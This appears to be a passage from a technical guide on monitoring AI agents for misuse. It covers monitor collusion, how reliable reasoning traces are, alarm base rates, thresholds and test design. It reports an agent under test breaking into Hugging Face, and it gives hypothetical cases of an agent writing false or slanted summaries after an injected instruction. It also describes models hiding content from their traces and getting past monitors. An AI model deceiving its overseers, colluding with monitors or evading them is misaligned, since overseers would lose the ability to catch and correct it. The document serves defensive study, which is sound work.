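Four months after the March report, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes a sophisticated operation that lasted several days and also targeted OpenAI's own systems. *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that the operation surprised officials. The agent responsible was being tested, so the break-in was not necessarily a failure of the monitor for coding traffic. But it does show that a clean record in one kind of work is poor evidence of how agents will behave in another.

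Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored its internal coding agents but generally reviewed only a sample of its test sessions, after they had ended. By the end of August, it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

### A model judging its own kind

OpenAI used one of its newest models to monitor the work of its other agents. If these models had developed aims of their own, the monitor might share them and withhold what it found. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between monitor and model among the ways monitoring can fail, along with the monitor being too weak.

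Even without colluding, two models with similar training may accept the same bad excuse. If the refund agent treats customers' addresses as a normal part of a refund summary, a monitor built on the same model may do so too.

An OpenAI employee who worked on the system accepted that this is a concern and that the company has to watch for collusion and measure it. The employee still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, because the misalignment OpenAI had observed was mostly an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to, rather than a plan that several models might share. OpenAI also checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

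How much the additional monitors help depends on whether they miss the same sessions. If monitor 1 misses a share $m_1$ of harmful sessions, and monitor 2 misses a share $m_{2|1}$ of the ones monitor 1 has missed, both miss

$$m = m_1 \, m_{2|1}$$

Suppose the newest model misses 20% of harmful sessions and an older one misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both models miss only 6% of harmful sessions. But if the older model misses 90% of the sessions that the newest one missed, both miss 18%, and the second reading adds very little.

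An older model may therefore be worth using even if it is a worse monitor overall. A small new model is a less obvious choice, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, so it could have the same faults. A model from another company would probably be more independent still, but the operator would have to send that company whole sessions, which for the refund agent include customer data.

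OpenAI's reply is reasonable for the overreach it has found, since a model has no evident reason to cover up another model's overeagerness. It is weaker against a misaligned model, because the checks that had found no scheming relied largely on the monitors whose honesty is in question.

### How far to trust reasoning traces

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that when models "think" in human language, overseers have a rare opportunity to check their reasoning for an intention to misbehave, but warn that this opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the case for monitoring reasoning, finding that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

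OpenAI's confidence in its internal monitoring depended on the monitor being able to read the agent's reasoning. When someone asked in March how the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to avoid detection, a staff member answered that the agent would first have to think of a way to do it. The models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning traces, so the monitor should be able to read the plan there. This works only while models need to write down their reasoning for hard tasks and cannot choose what to leave out.

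Both conditions are now weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It also found that recent models more often got past a monitor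 that received only their actions.

The 40-minute figure matters most for complicated misuse, such as a break-in that takes days of planning. The refund agent would need hardly any thought to leave complaints out of a summary, so even an older model could have done it without writing down why.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing anything down, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results, can increase a model's control over its traces, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures, unwritten reasoning and control over traces, imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour.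 But they expect traces to become less useful as models get more intelligent, and developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction to prevent that.

Developers can also accidentally make the traces less reliable. If the grader in reinforcement learning reads the reasoning as well as the result, it may reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent. The model could then learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI has a policy against such grading, but a new automated check found it in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had used as its monitor.

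OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability in these models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an outside review of that analysis. It adds that Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributes the mistake to several misconfigurations, and partly because of it, froze changes to its training environments in April for about a month to rebuild the system.

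A policy against grading traces does not remove all the pressure on them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the trace and the graded answer, so training that changes how it writes one may also change the other. The paper also mentions latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers instead of in words, so a monitor would have no text to read.

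There is some evidence that developers can reverse the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the trace, $Y$ is the output and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a monitor initially assigns a 50% probability to the agent writing an honest summary and 50% to a slanted one, so its uncertainty is one bit. If a typical trace raises the probability of one of them to 90%, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace has supplied 0.53 bits of information.

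This method avoids the risk that the model simply learns to satisfy a particular monitor, because it doesn't train the model to do so. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that hadn't been altered this way. But a monitor can predict an output from a trace without learning the motive. For example, "Keep the summary short and positive" would help a monitor predict a slanted email, but wouldn't explain why the agent wanted to write one.

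Many operators can't read the full traces. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed what the main vendors offered in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may drop the one sentence that matters, so a company that buys its model from a vendor may have a much weaker monitor than the vendor does.

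An operator should therefore treat a revealing trace differently from a clean one. If the agent writes that it will hide the complaints from Dana, that is strong evidence, even if reasoning traces are generally hard to monitor. The value of a clean trace depends on how often harmful sessions leave a clue. If 60% do, and legitimate sessions almost never contain anything similar, a clean trace reduces the odds of harm to about 40% of what they were. If only 5% do, the odds barely change. Even so, the AI Security Institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet, so discarding the traces would make monitoring worse.

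### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can rarely check how well a company monitors its own agents. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave METR a limited chance to. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models would misuse their access to an organisation's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent security incidents.

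Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge. Monitoring matters most for the claims about what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers it likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it knew of the misalignment or if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affected everything the model did.

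Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk was probably low. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

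The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR made no redactions and did not change its conclusions. METR's reason for the low risk is temporary, because models keep getting more capable and a monitor that was good enough for a limited model may not be good enough for its successor.

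### When this method catches a false summary

A whole-session monitor can catch the false summary in case D if it has the complete tickets and the email and is instructed to compare them. Suppose 100 of 300 tickets are complaints about one faulty product, but the summary mentions "a few isolated complaints". The monitor can label each ticket by product and count the labels. Even if it gets 5% of the labels wrong, its count will be off by at most 15, which is far too little to explain the difference.

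The comparison doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning trace, so it would still work if the agent wrote nothing about its purpose. But to find out why the summary is false, the reviewer would need other evidence from the session, such as a ticket in which a seller had planted a request to play down complaints, or a trace in which the agent decided to play them down.

The monitor can easily lack the information it needs to detect misuse, because the operator may have logged only the start of each tool result or removed product names along with personal data. A general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour may not be enough either, because a calm, well-written summary from the agent doesn't look suspicious. If the monitor reads the summary before the tickets, it may simply accept the agent's account of them.

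A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. The agent might describe three unusual refunds in detail and mention the faulty product in half a sentence at the end. The tickets would not contradict the summary, so the agent's reasoning might be the only sign that it had meant to mislead. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

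The operator can make such a summary easier to check by changing the task to ask for the number of refunds and complaints for each product. To hide the faulty product, the agent would then have to leave out a number or give a wrong one. The monitor, or a short program, can check each number against the tickets before the email goes to Dana.

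## Setting alarm thresholds and testing a monitor

Every monitor sometimes flags legitimate work. Because misuse is rare, even a monitor that seldom does so can raise far more false alarms than true ones. An operator has to allow for this when choosing a threshold, deciding what an alarm should trigger and interpreting test results.

### The base-rate problem

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the miss rate. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

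$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actions that are legitimate but flagged.

Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode (0.4% false positives and 17% misses). It would raise about 4,000 false alarms and eight true ones, so its precision would be about 0.2%. Catching all ten harmful actions would increase precision only to 0.25%. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%, or one in 120,000 legitimate actions.

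Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that it is a fallacy to judge a computer intrusion alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both could raise only one false alarm a day if two thirds of its alarms were to be true. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for such a site.

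Axelsson thought that even one false alarm for every true one might be too many. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would completely distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this with security staff.

Because misuse is rare, the absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than it looks. In the example with a million actions, more than 99.999% of the unflagged actions are legitimate. A monitor that never raised an alarm would do almost as well on this measure, because 99.999% of all the actions are legitimate.

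Published tests often hide the problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. In test sets that also included normal cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the refund agent's base rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

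*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes the same correction for a detector of failed agent runs. Precision was around 0.97 or higher on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. It would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did.

The operator also has to decide whether to measure false alarms per action or per session. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% in a session with 25 checked actions and about 55% in one with 200 ($1 - 0.996^{200}$). A million actions would fill 5,000 of the longer sessions, and about 2,750 of them would contain a false alarm. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because someone whose work looks unusual will set off the same rule repeatedly. The average would still be 0.8 false alarms per 200-action session, but fewer sessions would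 have any, and those would have several each.

### Combining weak signals

A monitor can do better if it combines several pieces of evidence. This is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of harmful cases for each legitimate one. The likelihood ratio of a signal measures how much more common the signal is in harmful cases than in legitimate ones. If the signals are independent within each group, their likelihood ratios multiply:

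$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(s_1 \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s_1 \mid \text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s_2 \mid \text{legitimate})} \times \cdots$$

Suppose the refund agent is about to send an email, and the odds that the email is harmful are 1 to 100,000. The recipient is outside the company (a likelihood ratio of 4), the agent has read more customer records than the tickets explain (a ratio of 5), and a detector has found a possible injected instruction in a ticket (a ratio of 10). Multiplying these ratios gives $4 \times 5 \times 10 = 200$, which raises the odds to 1 to 500.

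Together, the three signals are about as informative as a single alarm from auto mode, which has a likelihood ratio of $0.83/0.004$, or roughly 208. If auto mode also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the other three signals, the probability of harm would rise to about 29%. That would be high enough to justify interrupting someone's work, even though each of the four signals is nearly useless alone.

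But the signals are probably related. The quarterly breakdown for the tax adviser involves both an outside recipient and a large read of the customer list. Suppose 80% of the legitimate emails to outsiders follow a large read, and so do 80% of the harmful ones. Once the monitor has counted the outside recipient, the large read adds no information, so its likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1. The combined ratio is then 40 instead of 200, and the odds are 1 to 2,500. Multiplying the original ratios would have counted much the same evidence twice. Multiplying can also understate the evidence, as it does if the signals hardly ever occur together in legitimate work.

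In *Agentic Security*, a survey of AI tools for penetration testing that shares its title with another paper, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) find the same limit when one model checks another's verdict, since the second model adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. Abbasi and colleagues gave the same monitoring prompt to Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models' verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score doesn't show how many errors they shared, because it also counts agreement on verdicts that both got right, so an operator needs to compare the errors separately.

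The safest way to handle related signals is to count how often they occur together in legitimate sessions. If three signals occur together in 30 of 100,000 such sessions, a rule that requires all three has a false positive rate of 0.03%, whether or not the signals are independent. The operator can measure this rate without examples of misuse, but needs some to estimate how much misuse the rule would miss.

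### Cheap filters before costly checks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces first stages that use little computation, like auto mode's, to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images. That system quickly rejected most of the image and concentrated its computing power on the rest. For a language model, the first stage can be a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers. The paper cites research in which a probe followed by a language model performed almost as well as the language model alone, with little more computation than the probe needs.

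A cheap filter can also remove most of a system's ability to detect attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on website requests, using types of attack that were absent from the detectors' training data. One type was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders a site is meant to share. The paper's main detector, Jev, would cost about $93,000 a year for ten million requests a day. To save money, a first stage forwarded only the 20% of traffic it rated most suspicious. In every arrangement, the whole system flagged about 5% of legitimate requests.

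| First stage | Share of unseen path traversal attacks caught |
|---|---|
| None (Jev checks everything) | 99% |
| Rules that score how unusual a request is | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| A model that counts short runs of text | 19% |

The rules did best here, perhaps because they were not trained on attacks and so were not tuned to particular ones. But they gave most of the recent login-bypass attacks a score of zero, the same score they gave most legitimate requests. The system then caught only 29% of those attacks, so a filter that works well for one kind of misuse may miss most cases of another.

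The refund agent could easily have this problem. A lightweight first-stage filter that forwards only sessions with an outside recipient would catch case B (the customer list goes to an outsider), but the second-stage monitor would never receive case C (customer rows go to Dana) or case D (a false summary). The operator should therefore test the first stage separately on each kind of misuse. Sending some unflagged sessions to the second stage at random also helps, though this will find only fairly common problems.

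### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* caps the share of legitimate sessions a monitor may flag, at 10% in its tests, and compares how much misuse each monitor catches under that cap. It doesn't use F1, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases in the test set.

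A real team should base its budget on how many alarms its reviewers can read. Suppose a company runs 1,000 refund sessions a day and its reviewers can read 20. The operator can score a few thousand recent legitimate sessions and choose the threshold that 2% of them exceed. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, at most one alarm in 21 will be true. Axelsson warns that when most alarms are false, people learn to ignore them, even if they have time to investigate every one. The operator could occasionally add a session with known misuse to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how often they miss it.

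A strict threshold also requires clean data. If the operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 0.1% of the supposedly legitimate sessions are harmful, the highest scores may belong to the harmful ones. A threshold set just above those scores would miss that misuse. Someone should read the highest-scoring sessions before setting the threshold.

An alarm threshold can produce many more false alarms when an agent starts using new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the sequence of tools an agent used. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 4.5% of legitimate sessions when all the tools had appeared in its training data, but 73.7% when none had. They largely fixed this by hiding some tool names at random during training, which kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

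Resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new kind of work reduced the false positives of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, but the neural network then caught only between 12% and 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate. Moving the threshold can always restore the number of alarms, but it doesn't improve the monitor's ability to tell harmful sessions from legitimate ones.

### Matching the response to the cost of an error

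A precision of 0.2% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what happens after an alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is true, $L$ the loss that a response would prevent and $c$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if

$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

The table applies this to two possible losses, measured in hours of work. The smaller might be a deleted file that a colleague has to recreate, and the larger might be a leaked customer list.

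| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed to prevent a 10-hour loss | Precision needed to prevent a 1,000-hour loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | 1 minute | 0.17% | 0.002% |
| Pause until a person answers | 10 minutes | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Investigate the whole session | 1 hour | 9% | 0.1% |

At a precision of 0.2%, blocking an action that might delete the file is worthwhile, but investigating every such alarm is not. For the customer list, even an investigation is worthwhile if it prevents the loss. An investigation that starts after the email is sent can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat, so $L$ is much smaller. A warning costs even less than a block, but the agent may ignore it.

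The operator can set several thresholds, with a warning at a low score and a pause at a high one. Repeated blocks can also justify a stronger response. If auto mode's false positives were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. When an agent is blocked three times in a row, it may be persisting with something harmful, or the classifier may be repeating the same mistake. A person should look in either case, which supports auto mode's rule of handing over to the user at that point.

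*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that specify how long to wait before acting on a signal, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless. Waiting can help if the refund agent has only read an unusual record, since its next step may explain why, but it is a bad idea once the agent is about to send an email.

Some attacks leave a monitor very little time to raise an alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a "harm window", which begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. The median window was two messages for prompt injections and ten for attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window. One type of monitor had an AUROC of 0.95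 on the split requests, but all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right time. An operator who wants to block actions should therefore test when a monitor raises alarms as well as whether it raises them.

### Building the test

The choice of legitimate sessions in a test matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Abbasi and colleagues' detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary legitimate sessions, but 39% of those the benchmark designers had made hard to distinguish from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary legitimate sessions and 3.9% with only difficult ones. The refund agent's test should include legitimate quarterly breakdowns, lookups of business accounts and tickets in which customers ask for something to be sent to a new address. The operator should report a separate false positive rate for each.

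Some test cases should differ only in what the user authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses 40 test scenarios, each under four authorisation contexts, for a total of 160 inputs. For the refund agent, one version of the request might ask for customers' addresses to be included in Dana's email, another might forbid them, and a third might not mention them. A monitor that gives the same verdict each time isn't taking into account what the user authorised.

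The test should also include tasks and tools that were not used to develop the monitor. Testing on new tasks greatly reduced the performance of one of Zavrak's detectors, but it made little difference in Abbasi and colleagues' main dataset, AgentDrift, where different tasks share the same tools. New tools mattered much more there. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 as the tools became unfamiliar, while a simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. An operator who tested only with familiar tools would have chosen the neural network, even though the simpler detector performed better on unfamiliar ones.

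Detectors can also pass a test by learning quirks in how researchers built the data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary legitimate training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo's recorded runs, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the runs without an attack. A detector that only weighed words reached an AUROC of 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on AgentDojo. When they trained it on AgentDrift instead, it scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, little better than guessing.

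An operator can look for such shortcuts by running a simple word-based detector on the same test. If it does almost as well as the real monitor, the test is probably too easy. The operator can also change something that an attacker controls but that shouldn't affect the verdict. When Abbasi and colleagues made the injected tool results longer, the share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

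The only monitor that worked on both datasets was AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that instructs a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It scored 0.93 on AgentDojo, though this may be inflated because Meta had evaluated it on that benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 3.8% of the legitimate sessions in AgentDojo but 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. A false positive rate measured on someone else's data is therefore a poor estimate of an operator's own, even for a monitor that needs no training.

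The harmful half of the test set needs both real and synthetic cases. Real cases show how the operator's agents go wrong, but they are few and include only what somebody noticed. Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers but are often too obvious. The operator can make them more realistic by inserting a harmful action into a real session, as Apollo Research did for auto mode. The operator should keep results separate for real and synthetic cases, and for different kinds of misuse. If 80 of 100 test cases resemble case B and the monitor catches all of those and no others, its overall miss rate is only 20%, even though it never catches cases C and D.

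Someone other than the operator should keep a hidden set of attacks and share only the results with the operator, as in Apollo's retest. The operator can still use those results to decide what to change next, so the set needs replacing from time to time. New attacks should come from people who know how the monitor works and try to get around it. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapted to the detector.

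The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent's model, the monitor's model, the instructions or the tools change. It is best to run the old and new versions on the same cases, because comparing two models case by case usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Suppose the old monitor missed 12 of 100 harmful cases, and the new one catches six of those but misses two that the old one caught. Only these eight cases, where the monitors differ, help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen 29% of the time. With 1,000 cases and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

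### How much a small test can show

Auto mode's miss rate of 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 real cases of overreach. A common way to express the uncertainty assumes that the error follows a bell curve, but this works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests and found that such intervals are usually too narrow. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

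$$\frac{\hat{m} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{m}(1-\hat{m})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the measured miss rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In the example with ten harmful actions, the monitor might therefore miss between one and three on average. The false positive rate of 0.4% is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 actions. Its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, if errors on those actions were independent.

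The bell-curve method fails completely when a test finds no errors at all, because the interval then shrinks to nothing and implies certainty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for this situation. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ operations, the upper limit for its rate is about $3/n$. This follows from asking how high the rate $r$ could be if a run of $n$ cases without one still had a 5% chance:

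$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule also shows how hard it is to prove that a monitor has very few false positives. In the earlier example, half the alarms would be true at a false-positive rate of 0.0008%. To show that the rate is below that level, an operator would need about 360,000 legitimate actions in a row without a false alarm.

In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit for the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%.

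The truth probably lies between these figures. Miller describes a standard error that adjusts for how similar the results are within each group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. This adjustment doesn't help here because, with no successes, the data can't show whether successes would have clustered. The cautious choice is to report the 4% limit.

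Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports Johann Rehberger's own estimate that the attack found later in August works 80% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Rehberger was looking for a weakness and the 72 scenarios were not a random sample of the attacks such a person might try.

The operator can calculate in advance how many cases a test needs. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 independent harmful cases. Running 40 scenarios ten times each would also produce 400 results, but could leave nearly as much uncertainty as 40 independent cases.
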